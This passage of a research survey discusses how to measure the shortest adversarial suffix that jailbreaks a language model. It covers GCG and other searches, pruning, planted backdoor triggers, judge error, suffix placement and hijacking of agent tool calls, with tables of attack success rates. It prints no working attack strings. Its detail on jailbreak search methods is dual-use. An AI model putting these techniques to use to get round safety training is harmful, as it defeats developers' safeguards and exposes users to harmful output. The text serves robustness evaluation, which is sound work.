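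Fort hypothesizes that an attack succeeds when the attacker controls enough of the input relative to how much of the output the attack must fix. A target of t tokens is one of V^t possible sequences, so specifying it takes t · log₂V bits. Fort defines the attack resistance χ as the number of input bits an attacker must control to determine one output bit. In the simplest case χ would be 1, and forcing one output token would take one input token. The counting formula gives the same answer if every output is equally likely, because then q = V^−t and k = t.

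Most of the experiments directly changed the vectors that the model looks up for tokens, which gives an attacker far more freedom than changing the tokens. In the smallest Pythia model, each vector holds 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits, compared with about 16 bits for a token. One passage of the paper gives the number of possible vectors as 2^2048, but the correct figure is 2^8192, which agrees with Fort's reported results. Attackers sometimes have this kind of access, because some systems that accept images feed them to the model as vectors.

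Fort changed the vectors of the first few tokens of a random text, trying to make the model continue with a randomly chosen string. For each attack length, the success rate fell as the target grew longer. Fort fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and read off the target length at which it crossed 50%. This length rose in proportion to the number of vectors attacked, and the slope κ is the number of output tokens that one vector controls. The attack resistance is then

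χ = (bits per vector) / (κ · log₂V).

For the smallest Pythia model, κ was 24.2, so χ = 8,192 / (24.2 × 15.6) = 21.7.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per vector | Output tokens per attacked vector (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410m | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
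| Pythia-2.8b | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

Fort stresses how little χ changes within the Pythia family, where it stays between 15 and 25 while the number of parameters grows fortyfold. At the bottom of the table, Pythia-1.4b, Phi-1.5 and Phi-1 have vectors of the same size and almost the same number of parameters, yet Phi-1 took three times as many bits per output bit as Pythia-1.4b. The size of the input space therefore can't fully explain the results. Something about how these models were built or trained also made some harder to steer than others, and a robustness measure ought to reflect that difference.

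The absolute values of χ depend on how many bits each number is counted as having. Fort suspects that the models don't use all 16. If they used only 8, every χ in the table would be half as large.

The experiment closest to an ordinary attack used tokens, on Pythia-70m only. Fort took random texts of 40 tokens and replaced the first few, one position at a time, trying all 50,000 or so tokens at each position and keeping the best. Fitting the same kind of curve gave the number of input tokens at which half the attempts succeeded:

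| Exact output tokens to force | Input tokens needed | Input tokens per output token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 33.4 | 8.4 |

Fort's weighted average is about 8 input tokens per output token (χ = 8.3), so tokens steered this model about 2.6 times as effectively per bit as vectors did. Fort considers a gap of this size close agreement for such a simple theory. The result is less convincing as a law of length, because it rests on three target lengths in one tiny model.

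These lengths are also only upper bounds, because a search that fixes each token before moving on to the next will miss combinations that work only together. As a bound on the typical minimum, 11.7 looks loose. For it to be the true minimum, the counting formula would need q to be about 10^−55, which is hard to believe for a single output token. Still, the figure is roughly in line with other searches. On a model a hundred times larger, Bhargava and colleagues used ten tokens or fewer and could force only 46% of targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary.

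Later work on bigger models has studied related questions without repeating the measurement. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) found that, on Llama 2, longer targets needed more attack tokens, perhaps with faster than linear growth. It also found 16-token strings that made a chat model end its answer at once, whatever text came before. These strings force a single output token, the one that marks the end, so 16 is comparable with Fort's 11.7. But they had to work in every context, and 16 may not have been the minimum.

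Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, used 20-token prompts to make GPT-3.5 Turbo output exact harmful strings of up to 20 tokens 97.9% of the time. That is roughly one input token per output token, where Fort needed eight. Differences in set-up probably explain most of the gap. Their targets were meaningful sentences, while Fort's were random tokens. Their search also started from a prompt that repeated the target, which solved 28% of the targets before any optimisation because the model tends to continue repetitions. Success dropped sharply once the target was too long to fit in the prompt. A rule that the added text may not contain the answer would exclude such prompts.

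### Why a jailbreak may need fewer tokens

By Fort's reasoning, a jailbreak should need fewer input tokens than forcing an exact string, because many different answers count as a jailbreak and the attacker has fewer output bits to determine. Fort's experiments did not test this inference.

By a rough calculation, a jailbreak could need far fewer input tokens than forcing an exact answer. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in a million tries, singling out that outcome takes about 20 bits, whereas specifying an exact answer of 20 tokens takes 312. At 8.3 input bits per output bit, the jailbreak would need about 11 tokens and the exact answer 166. Neither estimate is very reliable, since the 8.3 figure comes from one 70-million-parameter model and a crude search, but the ratio between them doesn't depend on that figure.

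Some evidence also suggests that an attack can be good at jailbreaking and nearly useless at exact control. Hayase and colleagues adapted AutoDAN, an attack built for jailbreaking, to force exact harmful strings from Vicuna. With suffixes of around 70 tokens, one version succeeded on 1 of 574 strings and the other on none. Their own method succeeded on 79.1% with 20-token suffixes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because AutoDAN ran with its default settings and a smaller search budget.

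Fort also tried to make one change to the vectors force different targets in several texts, and found that its reach was inversely proportional to the number of texts. If jailbreaks behaved like this, a suffix shared by 100 requests would need about 100 times as many tokens as a suffix for one. But many of the suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* transferred to other requests at no extra length. A suffix probably pushes the model towards complying in general, and the model then generates each answer on its own.

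Safety training could weaken this inference, because developers train models to avoid harmful answers but not particular strings of random tokens. Good enough training could make every harmful answer the attacker would accept less likely than a random string, and the jailbreak would then be harder to force than the string.

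## How can the minimal length be estimated?

We can treat the search for an adversarial suffix as a black box that takes a request, a length k and a search budget, and returns either a string of k tokens that jailbreaks the model or nothing.

A successful search is much more informative than a failed one. If the search finds a working string of 12 tokens, the minimal length for that request is at most 12, and no later experiment can raise that bound. If it finds nothing at 12 tokens, the minimal length could still be 12 or even 3.

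A failed random search is weak evidence that no jailbreak of a given length exists. If we test a million random three-token strings on a request and none works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million such strings work. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 3.3 × 10^13 three-token strings, so almost 100 million of them could still be jailbreaks.

### Four ways to search

**Exhaustive search** avoids the problem by trying every string. Here is the work for a single request, on an imaginary system that can generate and judge 10,000 answers a second:

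| Length in tokens | Strings to try | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 1.02 billion | 28 hours |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 104 years |

If an exhaustive search finds that every string of one or two tokens fails, the minimal length is at least 3. No other kind of search can establish a lower bound. But by the counting argument, the shortest jailbreak is about 3 tokens long when one random string in a trillion works, so exhaustive search becomes impractical at roughly the length the shortest jailbreak may have.

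The bound also depends on how many answers we sample for each string. With greedy decoding, one is enough. With random sampling, a suffix that works 90% of the time has a 10% chance of failing on a single answer, so we need at least two answers per string to reduce the chance of missing it to 1%. If the threshold τ is 0.02, we need about 150 answers per string for a 95% chance of detecting a suffix that succeeds 2% of the time.

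**Testing a grid of lengths** takes much less computation. The researcher runs a search at, for example, 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens and records which lengths work. Fort's fitted 50% point is a smoothed result of this kind. If the searches fail at 5 and 10 tokens and succeed at 20, the shortest working suffix might have 13 tokens, or even 7, because a failed search doesn't prove that no working suffix exists. A grid can also mislead because success under a fixed search budget doesn't always keep rising with length, as *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* showed in its test on Gemma-7B.

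The binary search that vision researchers use has a similar weakness. It is reliable only if failure at one size rules out every smaller size. If a search for a 16-token suffix fails, the procedure moves on to longer suffixes and would miss a 5-token one that works.

The natural way to find short jailbreaks is to **start with one token and try longer prompts until one works**. The clearest example comes from Bhargava and colleagues, who studied controllability and so targeted single output tokens. For each passage of text and each target token, they searched for a one-token prompt that would make the target the model's top prediction. If that failed, they tried 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and then 10 tokens, stopping at the first success.

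They used their own search method for strings of up to three tokens and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) for longer ones, because each worked best in that range. GCG is a widely used search that improves a string one token at a time, using the model's gradients to shortlist replacements. Because the measured curve combines results from both methods, a bend near four tokens could come from the change of method.

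How often they succeeded depended heavily on the target:

- When the target was the word that really came next in a Wikipedia passage, a prompt of at most 10 tokens worked for 97% of 5,000 passages on Falcon-7B, an open-weight model.
- When it was one of the 75 next tokens that the model itself thought likeliest, the figure was 89%.
- When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, from likeliest to least likely, it was 46%.

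Among the evenly drawn targets that the search reached, prompt lengths looked much the same regardless of how the model initially ranked the target token. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the top prediction.

The other 54% of those targets are harder to interpret, because some may be impossible to produce with 10 tokens, while for others the search may have missed a prompt that works. Bhargava and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what prompts can do. Some of the lengths they found are also slightly too long, because the search skipped 5, 7 and 9. They didn't test jailbreaks, but the same procedure would work for jailbreaks, with a judge in place of the test for the target token.

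**Pruning** shortens a long adversarial string that already works. The simplest version tries deleting each token in turn, keeps a shorter string that still works, and repeats until deleting any single token makes the attack fail. This takes few tests, at most 465 for a 30-token suffix, although each test may need several sampled answers.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tested how many tokens they could remove from harmless prompts. They used a variant of GCG to find 10-token strings that made Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, write a particular sentence ending. Of the 208 strings, 73% could lose at least one token and still produce the ending, and those lost 2.6 tokens on average. The last token could almost never be removed, probably because the model's continuation follows directly from it.

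The same study shows why a failed search is weak evidence that no string of that length works. When the researchers searched with fewer than 10 tokens, they usually couldn't find a string that produced the target. Yet pruning showed that most of their successful 10-token strings contained a shorter working string, so short solutions existed but were easier to find by cutting down longer ones.

For jailbreaks, *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) builds pruning into the search. During the attack, the method learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each suffix token as an estimate of how much the token matters. It drops tokens with low weights and restores them if the attack's score gets worse. Starting from 30-token GCG suffixes, it removed an average of 10.5% of the tokens on the 13B Llama 2 chat model, 9.9% on the 7B version and 2.1% on Vicuna. The largest reduction shown in the paper's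 examples was from 30 tokens to 18.

With pruning, the attack success rate averaged over the three models stayed at 77% for 20-token suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for 30-token ones. But with only 50 requests per model, a moderate loss would be hard to detect. For the larger Llama 2 model at 20 tokens, the 95% confidence interval was 62% to 86% without pruning and 53% to 79% with it.

Pruning a 30-token suffix by 10.5% leaves about 27 tokens. Pruning only shortens the suffix it starts from and never tries unrelated ones, so this result doesn't show that jailbreaks of these models need 27 tokens. A different kind of search, used in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, produced additions that averaged under 3 tokens.

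Pruning can also miss a shorter working version of the suffix it starts with. Suppose the attack still works when an opening and a closing bracket are both removed from the suffix, but fails when only one is removed. A procedure that deletes one token at a time will keep both.

Every real success gives an upper bound on the minimal length, so a researcher can use all four procedures on the same request and keep the smallest result. Exhaustively testing single tokens takes very little compute. An upward search can cover the next few lengths, and if it fails, a search at 20 or 30 tokens followed by pruning may still lower the bound.

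### Testing the search on problems with known answers

We can estimate how much a search misses by testing it on problems that we know have solutions. We can't estimate this from its failures on real requests, because we don't know whether those have solutions.

Carlini and colleagues built their tests on GPT-2 by brute force. They put up to a million strings in front of each of several Wikipedia passages and recorded what the model wrote next. They then chose next words that appeared for only about one string in a million. Each test therefore has at least one solution, and a search passes if it finds any string that produces the chosen word.

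The better of the two searches tested, ARCA, passed 11.1% of these tests when it had as many tokens as the known solution and 30.6% when it had ten times as many. At these rates, out of 100 requests, ARCA would report a length no greater than the known one for 11, overestimate the length by up to a factor of ten for about 20 more, and report no length for the other 69.

In the same study, the two searches could add 30 tokens after a question to Vicuna, and they made it produce toxic text only 8% and 1% of the time. The GPT-2 tests show that the searches were too weak for these low rates to establish that Vicuna is robust to 30-token attacks. Stronger searches have appeared since, so these percentages are out of date, but the same test works for any search. Its main limit is that it can only use problems that brute force can solve. If real jailbreaks are a million times rarer than the strings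 in these tests, a search could do well on the tests and still miss most jailbreaks.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) had already made the general case for this kind of check in computer vision. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, they modify an image classifier slightly so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example, then run the attack on the modified classifier. An attack that still fails is too weak to test the original classifier's robustness. Of the 13 published defences they checked, 11 had been evaluated with attacks that failed this test.

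With language models, one can go further and plant the solution during training. For a 2024 competition, Rando, Croce and colleagues trained five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on tampered data, so that a different secret string switched off each copy's safety training (*Competition Report*). For each copy, entrants had to find a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible, as scored by a reward model. A 32,000-token vocabulary allows more than 10^22 strings of just 5 tokens.

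Of 12 entries, only two found a string that beat a planted one, both on the same copy out of five. Five entries closed less than a quarter of the gap between adding no string and adding the planted ones. The two best teams had an advantage that an ordinary evaluator lacks. All five copies came from the same base model, so the teams could compare them to see which tokens the tampering had affected. The winning team's better string shared no tokens with the planted one, so a planted string, like any other successful string, gives only an upper bound on the minimal length. Planted strings may also be easier or harder to find than natural jailbreaks, because the tampering made them unusually strong.

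For very small networks, researchers can calculate the true minimum and compare it with an attack's estimate. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* for a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Under the L-infinity norm, the provably smallest changes were about 12% smaller on average than those a strong attack had found, and in many cases 30% or 40% smaller. When the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly on that image for other labels too.

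The error was far worse on a larger digit classifier. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), a new search lowered the estimated median change needed to fool the network from 3.24 to 1.15, so the older search had made the network look nearly three times as robust. These errors don't average out over many images or requests, because a search whose successes are real can overestimate the minimum but can't underestimate it.

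### When some searches fail

Any realistic set of requests will include some on which the search finds nothing. Suppose an upward search tries every length up to 20 tokens on ten requests. It finds adversarial inputs of 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 12 tokens for seven of them and fails on the other three.

The median found length is 7, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. It would be the same whatever lengths the three failures had, as long as they were all above 8. The share of requests jailbroken is 60% within 8 tokens and 70% within 20. The mean is undefined because three requests have no length to average. Leaving them out gives 5.6 tokens, which makes the model look less robust because it ignores the requests the model handled best. Entering them as 20 gives 9.9, which counts the failures as successes at 20 tokens.

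Statisticians call such data censored when we know that something hadn't happened by the time we stopped looking, but not when it would have happened, as in a medical trial that ends with some patients still alive. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) apply methods for censored data to jailbreaking. They count how many attack strategies it takes to make an AI agent complete a harmful task, and set the number to infinity if none of the allowed strategies works. Each strategy spans several messages, but the same mathematics applies to counting tokens.

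The Kaplan–Meier curve helps when searches stop at different points. Suppose that one of our three failures had stopped at 4 tokens because the computer time ran out. We don't know whether that request would have broken at 5 tokens, so the method leaves it out of the count from there on. At each length, the method multiplies the share of requests still unbroken by the fraction of the remaining requests that survive that length. Up to 3 tokens the estimate stays the same, with 70% of the requests still unbroken. At 5 tokens six requests are left and one of them breaks, so the share becomes 0.7 × 5/6, or 58%. The same steps give 35% unbroken at 8 tokens, so the estimated success rate is 65%, compared with 60% from a plain count.

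This is valid only if the researcher's reason for stopping was unrelated to how hard the request was. If the researcher gave up on a request because it looked hopeless, the method will underestimate the model's robustness.

The other tool is a restricted mean, which caps lengths at a stated limit before averaging them. For our ten requests, the mean length "capped at 20 tokens" is 9.9, the same number as before, but the label now makes the cap clear. Talokar and colleagues instead add up the heights of the success curve at every step up to the limit, so a higher total means a weaker system. Here the total would be 10.8 out of a possible 20. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of how long models stay consistent in hostile conversations, writes "8.0+" for groups whose median lies beyond its eight-round limit.

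The analogy with medicine is limited because a search can miss short adversarial inputs. A patient who is alive after five years has certainly survived five years, but a request may have a minimal length of 3 even if a search up to 20 tokens found nothing. All of these methods therefore describe how well a particular search did against the model. Only the successes give information about the minimal length itself, and each one gives an upper bound. In our example, they show that at least 60% of the ten requests have a minimal length of 8 or less and that the median minimal length is at most 7, but they put no upper limit on the mean.

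### Successes that aren't real

These estimates assume that every input counted as a successful jailbreak really is one. If one is not, its length may be below the true minimum, so it is no longer a valid upper bound.

Chance is one reason a search can report a suffix that rarely works. Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidate suffixes once each, and each works 1% of the time. About 10 will pass, and a search that stops at the first pass will report a jailbreak that fails 99 times out of 100. The search can avoid this by testing the suffixes that pass again on new answers. One more answer each would leave an average of 0.1 of the 10, and only those that remain need the full 29-answer test. Retesting adds very few answers to the search.

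Upward searches are especially prone to false alarms because one can occur at every length they try. If the chance is 5% per length, a request whose true minimal length is 11 tokens has a 40% chance of being assigned a shorter one.

Retesting doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier built for the job caught 97% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged weren't harmful. Three general-purpose chat models caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers, but 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful. The classifier would tend to make the estimated minimal lengths too short, and the chat models would tend to make them too long. Gao also put a single sentence of refusal in front of harmful answers that the chat models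 had caught, and the models reversed 39% to 88% of their verdicts. They could easily miss an attack that gets the model to apologise and then comply.

Gao suggests correcting an attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. For the classifier, this would lower a reported 70% to 58%. The correction is reasonable for a finished set of attacks, but it doesn't carry over to a search. If one candidate in 1,000 works and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, every 1,000 candidates will produce about one real success and ten false ones, a precision of 9%. This problem matters most at the shortest lengths, where working strings are probably rarest.

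In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 answers from real attacks that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, then ran four other judges on a balanced subset. On average, these judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. The answers were probably harder to classify than ordinary ones because an automated judge had picked them out, but a search for short jailbreaks selects its answers in the same way, by keeping whatever the judge accepts.

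In one comparison from that study, an attack that tries thousands of random variations of a request had the highest success rate before the correction for precision and the lowest after it. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before counting the request as broken. If 30% of flagged answers are real and the errors are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five is real. That is enough to show that the model can fail, but not that a particular suffix works reliably. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed and were wrong. A list of shortest suffixes may include only a few dozen answers, so having people read them is probably quicker.

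Failure First, a small independent project built by the researcher Adrian Wedd, searched for the shortest prompt that would make a model follow a malicious instruction, and its results depended heavily on the judge. The first judge searched the answers for phrases such as "step 1" and rated 94% of the shortened prompts as successful, while a language model judging the same answers put the figure at 0%. The phrase search would have counted even harmless instructions, such as how to make tea, as a jailbreak. A later round counted any answer that treated the instruction as legitimate, and by that looser standard five short prompts worked 33% to 83% of the time. Failure First also sells red-teaming and safety audits, so its results are more useful as a warning about judges than as evidence about prompt length.

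The same caution applies to pruning. Mu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Their results therefore show that the shortened suffixes kept the model from refusing about as often as the full ones did, but not that the answers were equally harmful.

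## How much does the estimate depend on the attack used?

Researchers can only measure minimal length by using an attack, and different attacks give very different estimates for the same model. On Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta chat model that many attack papers use as a hard case, one attack needed 300 tokens to jailbreak 65% of requests, while another jailbroke 80% with 20 tokens. The two studies used different requests and judges, but that probably doesn't explain a fifteenfold gap in length.

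### Does a longer suffix work better?

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* tested suffixes of different lengths on Gemma-7B and found that 25 tokens worked best and 60 worst. The attack makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its answer with an agreeing word. At least one other length was worse at getting that word, but with 60-token suffixes the model often went on to answer a different request.

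Each search in this test had 1,000 steps. In the main experiments, the researchers allowed up to 10,000 steps and several restarts, and they jailbroke Gemma-7B on all 50 requests. The peak at 25 tokens therefore comes from short searches on one model, and longer searches might peak at a different length.

*LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) describes an attack that optimises a set of vectors inside the model and then has the model turn them into readable text. The paper tests it on Llama 2 7B with 200 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions. The success rate rose with length, from 13% at 50 tokens to 19.5% at 100, 42% at 200 and 65% at 300. Judged by this attack alone, the median minimal length would be between 200 and 300 tokens.

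Extra text alone rarely jailbreaks the model. When Li and colleagues had the model turn random vectors into text, that text worked on only 2% of requests. Their judge is a weaker point, because it only checks that an answer contains no refusal phrase and mentions keywords from the request. A stricter judge cut the success rate from 42% to 28%. If the share of false successes changes with length, the judge could account for part of the rise in success rate with length.

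Li and colleagues also ran GCG, the token-by-token search, with 200-token suffixes, and it succeeded on 39% of requests. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports a 45% success rate for GCG on the same model with 20 tokens. The two tests used different budgets, requests and judges, but there is no sign that ten times as many tokens helped.

Nurlanov and colleagues attacked Llama 2 with their own method, which improves a suffix by making random changes and scoring them with the model's token probabilities. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best. When they tried suffixes from this search on GPT-3.5 and Gemini, two closed models that the search had never used, shorter suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens did better. The researchers suspect that longer suffixes overfit to the model they were built on. If so, the best length for an attack depends on whether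 the attacker can search on the target or has to use suffixes found on another model.

All of these success rates are only lower bounds on the true length curve.

### The shortest successes

The shortest additions come from *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*. This attack extends the request one plausible token at a time and stops at the first addition that gets a harmful answer, however the answer is worded. For 11 of 18 open-weight models, it succeeded on every request from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own automated judge. The researchers report the average length of the successful additions for ten of those 11 models. The table below lists these averages next to the share of requests that each model answered harmfully with nothing added.

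| Model | Average tokens added | Success with nothing added |
|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B | 1.34 | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.56 | 66% |
| Orca 2 7B | 1.57 | 56% |
| Orca 2 13B | 1.58 | 64% |
| OpenChat 7B | 1.61 | 62% |
| Koala 7B | 1.74 | 52% |
| Koala 13B | 1.99 | 40% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.18 | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 2.28 | 28% |
| Vicuna 13B | 2.61 | 28% |

The models rank in almost the same order in both columns. The models that needed the shortest additions were mostly the ones that already answered most requests with no addition.

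A request that succeeds with nothing added has a minimal length of zero, but most of these requests can't have been counted as zeros in the averages. Starling answered 76% of the bare requests, yet its lengths have a mean of 1.34 and a standard deviation of 0.55, so at most about 14% of them could be zero. The two columns may cover slightly different requests, but that wouldn't explain such a large gap. Many of the one-token additions were therefore probably unnecessary, and the averages partly measure how readily the models comply without an attack.

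Vicuna 13B is a better test because it resisted most bare requests. GCG jailbroke it on 87.5% of requests with 20 tokens, while this attack succeeded on all of them with an average of 2.61 tokens. A researcher who ran only GCG at its usual length would have estimated the median minimal length at 20 tokens, several times too high.

The list leaves out the models on which the attack failed most often. The attack succeeded on only 30% of requests for Llama 2 7B, 42% for R2D2 (a model trained to resist GCG) and 45% for Llama 3.1 8B. An average over successes would leave out the 70% of Llama 2 requests on which the attack failed. These rates depend on a limit of 25,000 search steps per request. With more attempts, the researchers raised the success rate on Llama 3.1 above 80%.

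Some of the short successes may be false positives, because the search stops as soon as the HarmBench judge marks an answer as a successful jailbreak, and that judge agreed with human labels only about 93% of the time.

### Suffixes of the same length

Even at a fixed length, an attack's success rate depends heavily on the search method. Nurlanov and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 2 7B, using 20-token suffixes and the same amount of computation. GCG succeeded on 45% of requests, a basic version of their random search on 42%, and the full version on 80%.

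Most of the improvement came from choosing better among suffixes the search had already tried. A search usually keeps the suffix that makes one agreeable opening sentence most likely, but the model can write that sentence and then refuse. Nurlanov and colleagues instead kept a varied set of candidates and checked which ones led to harmful answers. A researcher using either basic search would have concluded that fewer than half of the requests could be jailbroken with 20 tokens, when at least 80% could.

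Suffixes from a single method also vary in strength. The 1,200 GCG suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* were all 20 tokens long, but the strongest jailbroke Gemma 2 2B on 20% to 60% of the test requests and the weakest on fewer than 2%. The collection exaggerates the spread somewhat, because it includes suffixes saved partway through a search and the researchers wanted a wide range of strengths.

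They also changed the search objective to favour suffixes that receive more of the model's attention. With the same suffix length and compute, the average share of requests that one suffix could jailbreak rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, where ordinary GCG suffixes already worked on 35% of requests, it rose only to 39%.

### Attacks can disagree about which model is stronger

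Attacks don't all overestimate minimal length by the same factor, so the ranking of models can depend on which attack we use. Nurlanov and colleagues collected success rates for seven attacks on five models. GCG succeeded on 44% of requests for Llama 2 and 9% for Llama 3, which makes Llama 3 look much more robust. The random search with a long handwritten template, from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, reverses that order, with 82% for Llama 2 and 95% for Llama 3. BEAST, an attack that builds its suffix from likely next tokens, succeeded on 93% of requests for Qwen 7B and 12% for Vicuna 7B, whereas GCG did slightly better on Vicuna than on Qwen. Most of these figures come from earlier papers with different lengths and budgets, but those differences are unlikely to explain reversals this large.

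Training a model against one attack can widen the disagreement between estimates from different attacks. In the HarmBench comparison, GCG succeeded on only 10.5% of requests for R2D2, which was trained against GCG, but TAP, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 77%. R2D2 would appear to have a very long minimal length if measured with GCG suffixes, even though it has little protection against an attacker who rewrites the request.

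*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* reports more mixed results. Training against 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate of PAIR, which also has another model rewrite the request, from 84% to around 50% on Vicuna-7B and from 71% to around 25% on Qwen2.5-7B. Training against longer suffixes lowered it little further. So resistance to suffixes carries over to rewriting to some extent, but among models trained this way, one that needs a longer suffix may be no harder to jailbreak by rewriting.

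### Before or after the request

Almost all of these attacks put their tokens after the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five 7B models with 100 AdvBench requests, optimizing the added text once as a suffix and once as a prefix, with GPT-4 as the judge. The suffix succeeded more often on Mistral (94% against 71%) and Vicuna (91% against 83%), while the prefix succeeded more often on Qwen2.5 (60% against 45%). For Llama 2 and an older DeepSeek model, the difference was five points or less, which could be chance with only 100 requests.

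They then tried each text both before and after the request and counted a success in either position. On Vicuna, this raised the success rate of texts built as prefixes from 83% to 99%. The effect was larger for suffixes built on Llama 2 and used against Vicuna. Their success rate was 24% when placed after the request and 73% when either position counted.

Moving an adversarial text to another position in the prompt adds no tokens, so a study that only tests suffixes could overestimate the length needed. But some of the gain from trying a second position may come from having a second try. If the model samples its answers at random, running the same text twice in the same position would also raise the success rate. Comparing the two would show how much of the gain is due to position.

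It isn't clear why the better position varies between models. In the work on Gemma 2, a GCG suffix acted mainly through the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's answer, and blocking its influence on those tokens consistently made the jailbreaks fail. Closeness to those tokens doesn't seem to explain the better position on every model, since prefixes are farther from them and still beat suffixes on Qwen2.5.

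### What the attacker wants the model to do

The length also depends on the task. Belkhiter, Zizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks*, studied AI agents, models that can call software functions. An agent reads a description of each function and picks the one that suits the user's request. The attack adds tokens to one description so that the model calls that function regardless of the user's request.

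On Llama 3.2 3B, a 500-round search hijacked 65% of the 200 test cases with 10 added tokens and nearly all of them with 60. On Gemma-7B, however, the success rate was lowest with 60 tokens.

Belkhiter and colleagues suspect that the size of the input matters. Function descriptions are long, so 10 added tokens made up about 1.5% of the input, and 60 tokens about 5%. In a typical GCG jailbreak, the request is a single sentence and the suffix is a quarter to a half of the input. Adding more functions to the list also made the search take more rounds. With a fixed search budget, the experiment can't distinguish a slower search from a longer minimal length.

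These lengths aren't comparable with jailbreak lengths. Safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse to call the wrong function, so needing 60 tokens to make it do so isn't evidence of strong refusals. The attack also has to force one exact output, as in Fort's experiments. But the judge only has to check for an exact name, so it makes almost no errors, and these success rates are more trustworthy than most.

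### Combining several attacks

Llama 2 7B appears in enough studies to show how far apart the estimates are:

| Source | Tokens added | Test requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* | under 10 | 300 from HarmBench | 30% |
| Nurlanov and colleagues, GCG | 20 | HarmBench | 45% |
| Nurlanov and colleagues, own attack | 20 | HarmBench | 80% |
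| *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* | 25, plus a template (about 480 in all) | 50 from AdvBench | 100% |
| Li and colleagues | 50 | 200 from AdvBench | 13% |
| Li and colleagues | 300 | 200 from AdvBench | 65% |

These studies used different requests and judges, so the table can't give a proper length curve. The "under 10" is also a general figure for its attack, not one measured on Llama 2. If the requests and judge had been the same throughout, the best available curve would be at least 30% at 10 tokens, 80% at 20 and 100% at 480. The results from *LARGO* would add nothing, because other attacks did better with fewer tokens.

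A proper combination needs the result for each request from each attack. Here is an invented example with three attacks and five requests, where a dash means that the attack failed:

| Request | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | – | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | – | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | – | – | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | – | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | – | – | 6 | 6 |

Attack A alone gives a median of 20 tokens. Attacks B and C each fail on three of the five requests, so neither gives a median on its own. But including them lowers the median to 6 tokens when we take the shortest success for each request, and this is the tightest upper bound the three attacks can give.

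Attacks that search in different ways are the most useful to combine, because they are more likely to succeed on different requests. Three variants of GCG, for example, might all fail on request 5. Length must also be measured the same way for every attack, including any template, and the shortest successes still need retesting.

Researchers should name the attacks along with the model when they report a result, for example "a median of at most 6 tokens under attacks A, B and C". Two laboratories that test the same model on the same requests with different attacks will probably get different numbers. The lower number is the better estimate, as long as the attacks behind it really succeeded.

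## How does tokenisation change the measured length?

The same adversarial text can contain a different number of tokens for different models. Each model has a tokeniser, a program that divides text into tokens, and developers often build their own.

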